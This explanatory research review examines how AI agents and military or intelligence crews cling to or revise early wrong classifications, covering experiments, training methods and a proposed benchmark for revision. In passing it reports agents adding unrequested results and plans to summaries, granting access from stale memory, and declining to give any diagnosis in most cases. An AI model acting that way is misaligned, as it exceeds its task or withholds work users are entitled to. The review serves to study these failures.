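Braitsch and colleagues also classified errors in their study of blood-cancer cases. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 reasoning traces, which 17 of the models wrote before answering. The most frequent errors were search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation), premature closure, and anchoring on a first impression despite contrary information.

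However, the grader found errors in only 8.8% of the traces and gave the reasoning an average of 8.2 out of 10, even though only 41.6% of the final-round diagnoses across all 32 models were fully correct. The traces could look good because they dealt with the information the models had. Models requested an average of only 1.8 items in the last round, and a model can reason well about two test results without requesting the decisive one. Braitsch and colleagues also excluded incomplete investigations from the list of errors because they measured those separately. Someone who looks for early commitment only in an agent's written reasoning will therefore miss much of the harm done by a narrow search.

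### A bad start or a hard task

Neither study can show that an early mistake caused a later failure, because hard tasks lead to more early mistakes and more failures. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and starts with a wrong label on 10 of the easy tasks and 40 of the hard ones. It fails 10% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, whether or not its first label is right. The agent then fails 66% of the tasks it first labeled wrongly and 24% of the others, even though the label has no effect on failure.

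| Tasks | Failures after a wrong first label | Failures after a right first label |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| All | 33 of 50 (66%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

In the bottom row, a wrong label appears to nearly triple the failure rate, although it has no effect in this example. Something similar may have happened in the cancer cases. The models that most often corrected a wrong first diagnosis also made the fewest wrong first diagnoses, as one would expect if some models knew more than others. Testing whether a wrong first answer itself causes later failure requires running the same agent on the same evidence without that answer, as Pagadala and colleagues did.

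No developer or evaluator seems to have published a first-hand, step-by-step account of what a current agent saw, opened and wrote while it pursued a wrong diagnosis for hours. Even such an account would not show whether the agent would have found the fault if it had started with a different idea.

### Ten runs of the same question

Mehta and Datta ran their agents on each question more than once, which shows how much an agent's path varies between runs. Their main agent used Llama 3.1 70B to answer 50 easy comparison questions and 50 harder ones that required at least two searches. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that it computes internally before producing its next word.

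For each question, they averaged the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of runs (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). They measured variation in run length as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. At step four, the correlation between the two measures was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data. Questions with more similar hidden states tended to have runs of more similar length, but one measure accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the other (0.35 squared).

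Similarity in the retrieved text explains much of this association. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text in their context, so they are likely to have similar hidden states and to continue in similar ways. The similarity of the retrieved text was more strongly correlated with the variation in length (−0.63) than the hidden states were. When Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero. On the hard questions, there was almost no correlation even without this control (−0.02).

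The similarity of hidden states also did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. On 62 questions, the agent was right in at least 80% of runs, and the average similarity was 0.903. On 21 others, it was right in at most 20% of runs and gave the same wrong answer in most of them. The average similarity for these was 0.932, and the two groups' scores overlapped. Taking the majority answer from ten runs would have given a wrong answer on all 21.

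Agreement between runs is evidence that an agent is stable, but only weak evidence that it is right. Ten runs that rely on the same misleading document are not independent and can all make the same mistake, as can two Patriot batteries affected by the same interference.

Mehta and Datta also told the agent at step three to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its run lengths then varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy did not detectably change. They never observed the agent rejecting a correction, so they could not say whether it ever settled too early. The three models they tested date from 2024, so current agents may behave differently.

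### Wrong claims in summaries

Min and Chen found that wrong claims seldom passed from one summary of an agent's history to the next. Of the entries about decisions and plans that had no source, only 20.5% reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. But each summary contained about four such entries, because the model kept writing new ones. Of the 29 sets of summary instructions they collected from widely used agent programs, 21 asked for decisions or next steps, which requires the model to reason about the task as well as record it.

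They also sorted the 29 failed runs they had traced to a summary entry. In 15 of them, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request. In three, the entry contained a claim that a tool's output had contradicted, which is the closest match to keeping a wrong label despite the evidence. In five, the agent followed an instruction to report a result nobody had asked for. In the other six, the summary carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete.

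Min and Chen also ran the same tasks with and without summaries, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of 168 tasks with its full history and 76.8% with summaries. Deleting unsourced entries from the summaries raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9%, depending on the model and the test. Some of the harm therefore came from what the summaries had added. But most of the unsourced entries concerned work still to do, so this is mainly evidence about mistaken plans.

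A summary can also make an agent lose a correct finding. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that had identified an 18-inch performer as Tom Thumb. After a faulty summary, the agent searched for the wrong entity and never recovered the original clues.

### Saved memory

Some products extract facts from a conversation and save them for later sessions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two of them with conversations in which someone mentioned that a user, Alice, was an administrator. Her access was later reduced to viewing files. When the conversation included this change, both products recorded it, and an agent using the saved memory did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products still recorded Alice as an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the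 other. Kwon used only four conversations for each condition.

The agent never received counter-evidence, so it had no correction to ignore. The products made the problem worse by removing signs of doubt. One turned a remark that a user had "mentioned" Alice's promotion into a plain statement of her access level. In a separate test, Kwon put different wordings directly into the prompts of five models. With a plain statement that Alice was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "probably", the figure ranged from 0 to 40%.

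Access to a second source solved the problem in Kwon's test. Three models that could also check a staff directory made the right decision every time. But the directory was always correct, so the test does not show what happens when both sources contain the same mistake.

Agents that save lessons from their own work may repeat an error for longer. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for wrong claims that persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents followed saved experiences closely and so spread the errors in them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tracked agents through several rounds of learning from their own records and found that later lessons were associated with earlier ones. Copied errors could explain this, but similar tasks would also tend to produce similar lessons.

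Rereading the original records might be safer than relying on a corrected memory. In *When Evidence Changes* (2026), agents that reread the records adopted replacement evidence more often, but the study's main planned tests showed no significant advantage.

### Handovers between agents

A handover between agents can remove doubt much as a saved memory can. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent may have to pass on a single answer while it is still considering several explanations, so the next agent never learns of the others.

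Handovers can also weaken a claim that should stay firm. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents passing on work turned requirements into caveats or optional checks, even when the underlying problem was still visible in the message. If an agent correctly found evidence against a label, that evidence could therefore reach later agents as only a caveat.

Even an accurate handover message may not change what the receiving model does. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports that the receiver can repeat an operation that the message correctly records as complete. To locate such a failure, an investigator has to check both what the message contained and what the receiver did next.

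### An opinion passed down a chain

On the Vincennes, the F-14 label spread over a shared voice net to people who seldom checked it. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) tested whether a slanted judgement would spread through a team of AI agents. They arranged agents in chains of three and asked them whether voters should remove particular Taiwanese officials from office, using 32 cases from 2025. Every agent received the same background evidence, but the first also saw ten real social media comments, most favouring removal. Each agent passed its opinion, confidence and reasons to the next.

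On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's opinion by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, which is 54% less than the first. When the later agents received an opinion that differed from what the same model had concluded from the evidence alone, they changed it 42% of the time. On average, they moved about a quarter of the way back to the model's own conclusion.

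The reasons in the message influenced later agents more than the opinion alone. Later agents' opinions differed from their evidence-only judgements by an average of 0.097 when they received the full message, but by only 0.021 when they received it without the reasons. Only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, so someone reading the messages would rarely have found the source of the slant. Agents were also more likely to repeat the opinion they received if it came from the same model (76%) than from a different one (53%). A team of copies of one model may therefore provide less independent judgement than its size suggests.

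Hsu and colleagues introduced the slant deliberately and used questions with no correct answer, so they measured influence rather than error. Their agents could correct one another because each had the original evidence. The experiment does not show how well a lead agent would do if it received only a sub-agent's summary.

### Failing investments, alone and in pairs

A team might also make its members more committed to a bad choice. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic psychology experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. In the original experiment, people escalated most when they had made the failing investment themselves. In the adaptation's basic version, OpenAI's o4-mini chose one of two company divisions to receive $10 million, learned how that division had performed, and then divided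 another $20 million between the two.

| Who decided | Result after poor performance |
|---|---|
| One model, which had made the first investment | Gave the failing division $4.65 million of $20 million |
| One model, taking over from someone else | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
| One model, advising an executive who wanted to reinvest | Supported the plan in 0 of 500 trials |
| One model, playing an executive with a personal stake | Gave it 69% of $50 million |
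| Two models with equal status | Escalated in 249 of 251 trials |
| Two models, one in charge and one advising | Escalated in 115 of 249 trials |

A single model normally moved money away from the failing division, and did so slightly more when it had made the first investment itself. Xiao and Yu likewise found no sign that ownership makes agents persist. The exception was a model that played an executive who had championed the division for over 20 years, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. That model may just have been acting out its role.

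The results for pairs are striking but hard to interpret. Barkett and colleagues reported average sums for single investors but the percentage of trials with escalation for pairs, so the two can't be compared directly. The figures for pairs also conflict. The average share of money that went to one division is given as 46% in one group, 99% in the other and 49% overall, but the groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%. The 46% and 99% are identical to the escalation rates, so they may have been copied into the wrong column.

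Barkett and colleagues did not test whether the models sought or read evidence selectively. A pair that kept funding a failing division might have discounted the bad results, or might have understood them and agreed to continue anyway.

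## Trials of training and instruction that encourage revision

A useful method has to make a crew or an AI model drop wrong classifications and keep the right ones. Teaching it to doubt everything is an easy way to make it change its mind more often, but doesn't meet that requirement. The US Navy had suffered from errors in both directions. The crew of the Vincennes fired on an airliner, Flight 655, and a year earlier the crew of the frigate USS Stark had not fired on the Iraqi jet that attacked them. Training that only made crews slower to call a contact hostile might have saved Flight 655 but left other ships open to attacks like the one on the Stark.

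### What the Navy changed after the Vincennes

According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the two incidents led the Office of Naval Research to sponsor a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes one part of the programme, a new display system for officers in a ship's combat information centre. Tests in tense coastal scenarios had indicated that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly. The prototype's six modules combined data for the officer. Its designers wanted to support two ways people normally judge a situation: recognising a familiar pattern, and building an explanation that fits the evidence.

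Such a display can prevent reading errors like those that are easy to make on a panel showing one altitude at a time. It helps less when an officer reads the altitude correctly and then explains it away. The programme's training had crews practise routine skills until these needed little attention, learn to recognise many typical situations, or work on getting information to the right person in time. After seven years, Johnston, Paris and Smith were still planning the research that would combine the displays with the training, as they report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*.

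### Imagining that the assessment is wrong

One TADMUS course dealt directly with revision. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, based it on interviews with officers about nine real encounters with contacts whose intentions were unknown. In one, an aircraft appeared close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, headed towards the ship and did not answer the radio. The ship's tactical action officer suspected an attack. Then the aircraft began to circle, and it was not using its radar. The officer could reconcile this with an attack only by supposing the radar had broken.

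The captain then considered that the aircraft might be American, with a failed radio, and flying the triangular course that signals a friendly aircraft coming home. It flew the triangle very badly, but the captain found a clumsy friendly pilot more plausible than an attacker who stopped to circle in plain view, and was right. Meanwhile, the captain had the ship's weapons made ready.

Cohen and colleagues teach this as a routine. An officer builds a story around the current assessment, including what should already have happened and what should happen next, and compares the story with the facts. If something doesn't fit, the officer tries to explain it, then asks whether the story now needs too many unsupported assumptions. If so, the officer builds a rival story. Throughout, the officer prepares for the possibility that the favoured story is wrong.

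The course uses an exercise called the crystal ball for officers who can't see any weakness in their assessment. The instructor says that an infallible crystal ball shows the assessment is false, although every observation is true, and asks the officer to explain how. When the officer offers an explanation, the instructor rules it out and asks for another. This makes officers consider how likely the evidence would be if a different classification were correct.

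The same exercise can also lead an officer to keep a wrong label. An officer who asks how an attacker could behave like an airliner will find an answer. The Vincennes's standing orders had already supplied one, the suicide attacker. Cohen and colleagues compare each such explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. They leave the officer to judge when that point has come.

They also teach officers to stop and think only if waiting is safe enough, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual. The Patriot crew that believed a missile was about to hit them would not have met the first condition.

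Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice on officers at simulated ship's displays. Each scenario paused three times so the officers could judge what one contact intended, list evidence against an assessment the researchers picked, and write down what they would do. In one trial, 40 officers took a 90-minute course and 20 did other activities. In the other, 35 officers had two two-hour training sessions, with no control group.

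| Measure | First trial (untrained → trained officers) | Second trial (before → after training) |
|---|---|---|
| Items of conflicting evidence listed per pause | 0.9 → 1.4 | 1.6 → 2.6 |
| Alternative assessments per pause | 3.3 → 3.6 (could be chance) | 2.7 → 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, in the scenario where training had an effect | 43% → 77% | 60% → 81% |
| Agreement with the expert in the other scenario | No change | No change |
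| Lead in confidence of the favourite assessment over the next | Up 12.5% (could be chance) | Up 20% (borderline) |

The officers' confidence did not fall, and their accuracy rose in one scenario per trial, so the training did more than make them doubtful. But the test questions explicitly asked for conflicting evidence, so the results show that trained officers can find more of it when asked, though they might not look for it unprompted on a busy watch. In the second trial, some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the rise in accuracy was statistically reliable only at the first of the three pauses. The expert who designed the scenarios also decided the right answers.

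In the first trial, training improved accuracy in a scenario where an approaching contact might have been joining a search and rescue or using it as cover for an attack. Untrained officers more often judged the contact hostile and tended to respond with fighters and fire-control radar, while trained officers tended to offer help with the rescue. The improvement therefore came from dropping wrong "hostile" labels. Cohen and colleagues do not say how many officers dropped a correct one. Accuracy did not fall in the other scenario, which is mildly reassuring, but the training still needs to be tested directly with crews facing a real attacker.

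### When more doubt was the improvement

An earlier trial comes closer to measuring revision, because Army officers rated how far they agreed with a series of assessments, read new information and then rated their agreement again. The assessments in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) were about a fictional invasion of an island. One was that most of the islanders would support American troops. Twenty-nine officers had taken a 90-minute version of the course at one base. The eight untrained officers were at another base, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

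On one problem, the untrained officers, unlike the trained officers, tended to become surer of their first assessment. On two others, the untrained officers gave up an assessment too readily, and the trained officers seemed to hold on to it better, although these two differences could be due to chance. On all three, the trained officers ended closer to a retired general's opinion. A course on revision should produce this pattern, with more changes of mind on some problems and fewer on others.

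The overall gains were small, and trained officers came significantly closer to the general's ratings on only two of eight problems. One was the islanders problem, which the general had picked beforehand as the most likely to benefit from questioning assumptions. On that problem, the trained officers' ratings were on average 0.68 points from the general's on a five-point scale, and the untrained officers' were 1.38 points away. The two groups' average distances from the middle of the scale, "don't know", were the same. The general's answer was therefore evidently "don't know", and the trained officers got closer to it by becoming less sure. Treating less certain ratings as more accurate is reasonable if the evidence was inconclusive, but any method that made officers more hesitant would have scored well on this problem.

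### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a more formal procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed. American and British government handbooks recommend it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses.
2. List the evidence and arguments that bear on them.
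3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with every hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis. The one with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
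7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Several steps address errors made in the military incidents. A crew that rated radio silence against both "fighter" and "airliner" would have seen that it fitted either. Asking which single item its conclusion depended on might have led the crew to re-examine the IFF reply.

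Step 5 is harder to defend, because it ignores all the evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence, rated from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A fits four of them very well and conflicts strongly with the fifth, so its score is −2. Hypothesis B has little support and conflicts mildly with one item, so its score is −1, and the procedure ranks B first. Yet if each of the four items is twice as probable under A as under B, and the fifth is four times as probable under B as under A, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1 in favour of A, assuming the items are independent and the hypotheses start out equally probable.

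The procedure also does not account for how common each possibility was to begin with. For a Patriot crew in Iraq, a table of consistent and inconsistent evidence would have left out how heavily friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy objects.

### Controlled trials of Heuer's procedure

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group took half a day's training in the analysis of competing hypotheses and had to use it, while the other could work as it liked and took the training afterwards. Both groups had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, each tribe's share of the population, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

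By Bayes' rule, the man most probably belonged to the Conda, with a probability of 46%. Analysts who ignored the tribes' sizes were likely to answer wrongly, because the facts about him fitted the Acanda, who were only 5% of the population, at least as well. Three of the 25 analysts using the procedure took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use it.

| | Using the procedure | Free to choose |
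|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Left two or more tribes tied | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Considered which evidence told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that agreed with their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The procedure increased the behavior it was meant to encourage but did not make analysts more accurate. The ties suggest that it mainly added indecision. When Mandel and colleagues examined the same analysts' numerical probabilities, the group without the procedure was slightly more accurate. A statistical correction helped far more than the training. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up consistently, then averaging across analysts, reduced the mean error by 61%.

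Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the contrary evidence. The trial therefore tests the procedure as people use it after a short course. Someone who followed it strictly might do better, or might do worse because of the flaw in step 5. The analysts also received all the facts at once and had no early label to give up.

Some earlier experiments did present evidence in stages. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Lehner and others in which 24 participants received evidence that favoured first one hypothesis and then another. The procedure reduced the influence of the first hypothesis on how novices rated later evidence. It did not do this for people with analysis experience, who were less biased from the start, and it did not appear to make participants more willing to switch hypotheses. In another experiment, the version of the procedure taught to Britain's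 intelligence community had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order of evidence.

### Teaching language models to test their guesses

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. Each of the 80 games begins with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime numbers", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime number". In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and is told whether they fit it.

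The main measure of bias is the number of tests that contradict the model's current guess divided by the number that agree with it, up to the first correct guess. Suppose the model guesses "all prime numbers" when the rule is "never increasing". If it tests 83, 47, 37, which agrees with its guess, it learns nothing from the "yes". It could instead test 8, 6, 4, which contradicts the guess, and the "yes" would show that the guess is wrong. A model that makes 20 contradicting tests and 40 agreeing ones scores 0.5.

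Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions from research on people. Under "think in opposites", the model picks one property of its last three numbers and proposes numbers with the opposite property. Under "dual goal", the model has to find two rules, one for numbers called DAX and one for all others, called MED. It then gets "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of "yes" or "no", so a test outside the favoured rule no longer looks like a failure. The table gives averages of their results for each kind of model.

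| Models | Instruction | Hidden rule found | Contradicting tests per agreeing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with extended reasoning | None | 42% | 0.30 |
| | Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| | Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Five without extended reasoning | None | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Think in opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| | Dual goal | 13% | 0.46 |

For the models with extended reasoning, the two instructions together raised the average from 42% to 56%. Without extended reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual goal did some harm, perhaps because keeping track of two rules was too much for these models. Without either instruction, individual models scored from 6% for the small model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may need less help.

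Within each group, models that made more contradicting tests tended to succeed more often. But models without extended reasoning, as a group, made relatively more contradicting tests than the others and found the rule less than half as often. A test that refutes a guess is only useful to a model that can work out a better one. Similarly, in Xiao and Yu's trials, MiniMax opened more contrary evidence when told to but became less accurate.

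The hidden rules also favoured this remedy because they were generally broad, as in Wason's experiment. Tests that fit the current guess were therefore less useful than they would have been with narrower rules.

The scoring cannot show whether the instructions made models abandon correct guesses, because a game counted as a success if any guess was right. A model that guessed the rule correctly in round 5 and dropped it in round 6 would have scored the same as one that kept it.

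### Building the habit into the model

An instruction in the prompt takes up space and has to suit the task, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour into Qwen3 models. They recorded how a model chose its tests when told to think in opposites. They then removed that instruction from the prompt and trained a model to produce the same choices, together with the reasoning behind them. The 72,000 training examples covered only how to choose tests, not how to guess the rule.

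A model trained on its own instructed behaviour did about as well without the instruction as it had with it. The 8-billion-parameter model gained most from imitating an instructed model four times its size, which almost tripled its success rate. Some of that gain came from copying a more capable model, since imitating the larger model when it had no instruction also helped.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the habit extended to other problems by using a puzzle psychologists designed for children. Some objects in a set are "blickets", and a machine lights up when the right combination of them is on it. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and what the machine's rule is. Models trained only on the number game did better at this than they had before, but they gained less than models that received the instruction during the puzzle. That instruction raised the 32-billion-parameter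 model's success rate from 57% to 86% with reasoning on, but lowered it from 64% to 56% with reasoning off.

The other test used competition mathematics problems. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. Training raised the share of problems the small model eventually solved from 33% to 60% on one set and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, could be due to chance. These totals include problems solved at the first attempt, so they don't isolate the effect on correction.

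More importantly, the models never had to decide whether an answer was wrong, because they tried again only after a wrong answer and the prompt told them it was wrong. A model that gave up every answer when asked to reconsider would not have been penalized.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to attempt each mathematics problem twice, without telling it whether its first answer was right. The reward favoured second answers that improved on the first. Before training, the model spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. After training, it repaired more than it spoiled, mainly because it stopped spoiling right answers. Much of an apparent gain in correction can therefore come from keeping right answers, which a researcher who counts only repaired errors would miss. The model received no new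 information between attempts, however, so the trial trained it to recheck its work rather than to respond to evidence.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to learn a traveller's preferences over several rounds from the flights the traveller chose. The models learned to imitate the predictions of a program that followed Bayes' rule. The program was often wrong in the early rounds because it had little evidence, but imitating it worked better than training on the traveller's actual choices, and the improvement carried over to other recommendation tasks. The program's early estimates were tentative and became firmer as evidence arrived, which is what a model needs to avoid committing early. But the researchers never gave the models a wrong label or changed the traveller's preferences, so the experiment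 does not show whether a model trained this way would revise a wrong answer it had already committed to.

### Storing rival explanations

Another approach changes what the agent program stores and leaves the model as it is. If the record contains only the favoured explanation, the agent has to invent the alternatives again each time something goes wrong. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps several explanations until there is evidence to choose between them. In their illustration, an agent believes that a chemical is stable up to 120 °C, heats it to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed. The cause could be the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel, so the system stores all three as hypotheses, each with a prediction that could turn out false.

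A hypothesis cannot guide the agent's ordinary decisions until it has passed enough separate tests in different episodes. Before running an experiment, the system sets out what would count for and against the hypothesis. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the system never treats the event that suggested a hypothesis as enough to establish it, and it does not count the agent's success in relying on a rule as new support for that rule.

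When a counterexample turns up, the system first narrows the rule to the conditions in which it still holds. If too little support remains, the system stops using the rule to make decisions but keeps the evidence for it. Later support can then restore a correct rule that was dropped because of a misleading reading. This method is slower, because even true explanations must be tested before the system uses them, and the experiments use up some of the agent's limited number of actions.

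On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, letting the agent use the rules it had learned raised its success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. This comparison tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gains of 23.9 and 31.3 percentage points came from keeping rival hypotheses. With GPT-5.4, a competing system that used a simpler memory of past actions and their results reached 72.4%, close to EvoBelief's 76.9%. EvoBelief's advantage was clearest in a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to discover numerical laws by experiment. It completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the hard ones, while the other systems completed none.

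In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) store rival hypotheses as lists of numbers instead of sentences, because an agent that keeps rewriting a short text summary may drop an alternative too soon. The memory has a common part for what is true under every hypothesis and separate, weighted parts for the alternatives. After each action, the system calculates how probable the result was under each hypothesis. A hypothesis's score is the logarithm of that probability minus the average across all hypotheses. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which provides the information Bayes' rule requires. A trained network then updates the memory and the weights, and its updates may depart from the rule.

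Ding and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use this memory. It completed 92.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and 83.5% of a set of simulated science tasks. PABU, a similar system with a text memory, completed 86.5% and 61.5%. The two systems did equally well on a third set, BabyAI. Gemini-3-Flash, with its full history and no special training, did better than the trained model on ALFWorld (97.5%) but worse on the science tasks (72.5%). LAMB's rate of redundant actions on ALFWorld was 17.7 percentage points lower than PABU's.

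Success rates and repeated actions do not show how either system treats a classification that was right from the start. An engineer could check this in EvoBelief, because every rule is readable and linked to the observations that raised or lowered its standing. LAMB's hypotheses are numbers with no fixed meaning, so an engineer can see that a weight has fallen but cannot directly see which explanation the agent has given up.

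## How to test whether an agent revises a wrong classification

A test of revision has to detect both when an agent keeps a wrong label and when it drops a right one. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a test separately, and these parts could be combined as follows.

### Building the cases

Suppose an agent has to find out why a website is down, and the cause is either a database fault or an expired security certificate, both equally likely at first. The first log is 6 times as likely under a database fault, so the odds become 6 to 1 for the database. Three later logs are 2, 4 and 3 times as likely under an expired certificate, so the odds fall to 3 to 1, then 3 to 4, then 1 to 4. The second of these later logs is the turning point, where the evidence so far first favours the correct classification (the certificate) over the early one. An agent that blames the database before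 that point is reasoning correctly.

If the first label were wrong in every case, an agent could score perfectly by always abandoning it. Half of the cases should therefore start with a correct label. These cases also need some counter-evidence, to detect an agent that abandons its label at the first contrary log. In a matching case, the first log and the first contrary log are the same as before, which brings the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the first label. The next two logs have ratios of 3 and 2 in its favor, which raises the odds to 18 to 1. The agent cannot tell the two kinds of case apart before it sees these later logs.

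In some cases, later evidence should show that the first log is invalid, for example because it came from another server, instead of just outweighing it. The agent then has to discard the ratio of 6 altogether. This may be harder, because agents tend to believe their tools. *RSure-Agent* (2026) studied agents that analyse satellite and aerial images and found that, in almost all the tasks with wrong tool observations, the agents relied on at least one of them in their later reasoning.

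Each case should also run in two forms. In one, the agent has to search for the later logs, and in the other, the test program puts them into its context. If an agent fails only when it has to search, its main problem is finding the counter-evidence. If it also fails when given the logs, it is misreading or discounting them. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) built a suitable setting for cloud outages in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. Their agents investigate alerts with simple tools that always return the same answer to the same query, and must give a reason for every query.

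### Comparison runs

An agent may give a wrong final answer only because the case was hard, so the main comparison is with a fresh copy of the same model that gets the same evidence but never sees the label. Another run replaces the label with a neutral history of equal length, as Xiao and Yu did.

Testers should also repeat every run, since models change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reassigned the letters that marked ten possible diagnoses and changed nothing else. This changed the outcome in 9.7 to 28.8% of cases, depending on the model. A tester who runs each case only once could mistake this instability for an effect of the label.

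Asking an agent about its classification during a run can change what it does next, so Feng and colleagues copied the conversation at each step. They used the copy to measure the probability the model assigned to each diagnosis, and let the original continue undisturbed.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Steps to revision | Steps from the turning point to the agent's change to the right label |
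| Wrong labels kept | Share of cases with a wrong first label in which the agent still holds it at the end |
| Right labels dropped | Share of cases with a right first label in which the agent ends with another |
| Harmful actions | Actions after the turning point that do damage if the early label is wrong |
| Misstated readings | Raw readings that the agent repeats with a different value or meaning |

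Unlike the Martingale Score, these measures require a known right answer, so they can detect an agent that never changes its mind. Runs that end without an answer need their own category, because the agent has neither kept its label nor replaced it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no diagnosis in 59.8% of the cases that Feng and colleagues set it.

The share of runs in which the agent revised within 5, 10 and 20 steps after the turning point is a better measure than the average number of steps to revision. The average leaves out runs without a revision, so an agent that rarely revised but did so quickly would look good. A change before the turning point should count separately, since the agent reached the right label without enough evidence for it.

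Testers should list the harmful actions in advance and keep sensible precautions off the list. In the outage example, restoring the database from last week's backup would needlessly destroy recent data. Making a new backup would be reasonable even for an agent that thought the database was probably fine.

### Misstated readings

Of these measures, misstated readings come closest to the altitude reports on the Vincennes, because they are found by comparing what someone reported with what the instrument showed. An agent could do badly on all the other measures if it read everything correctly but gave it too little weight.

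Testers need to know whether the errors favour the label before they can attribute them to it. Suppose agents with a label misstate 30 of 1,000 readings, 24 of them in the label's favour, while fresh agents misstate 12, six in each direction. The 18 additional errors all favour the label. If they had been split evenly between the two directions, a long context or careless copying would be a better explanation.

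Fogarty suggested that listeners mistook range for altitude, so testers should also be able to control for mixed-up numbers. They could place two similar numbers side by side, so that swapping them would support the label in half of the cases and contradict it in the other half. An agent that simply mixes up numbers should do so about equally often in both halves.

No published study seems to have measured whether a label makes agents misstate readings, but several have measured misreading itself. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) checked by hand what three agents had read on the screens of a shopping app during failed tasks. Almost all the failures came from later reasoning, not misreading. The study did not use an AI judge, because a model that misreads screens can't reliably tell whether another model has.

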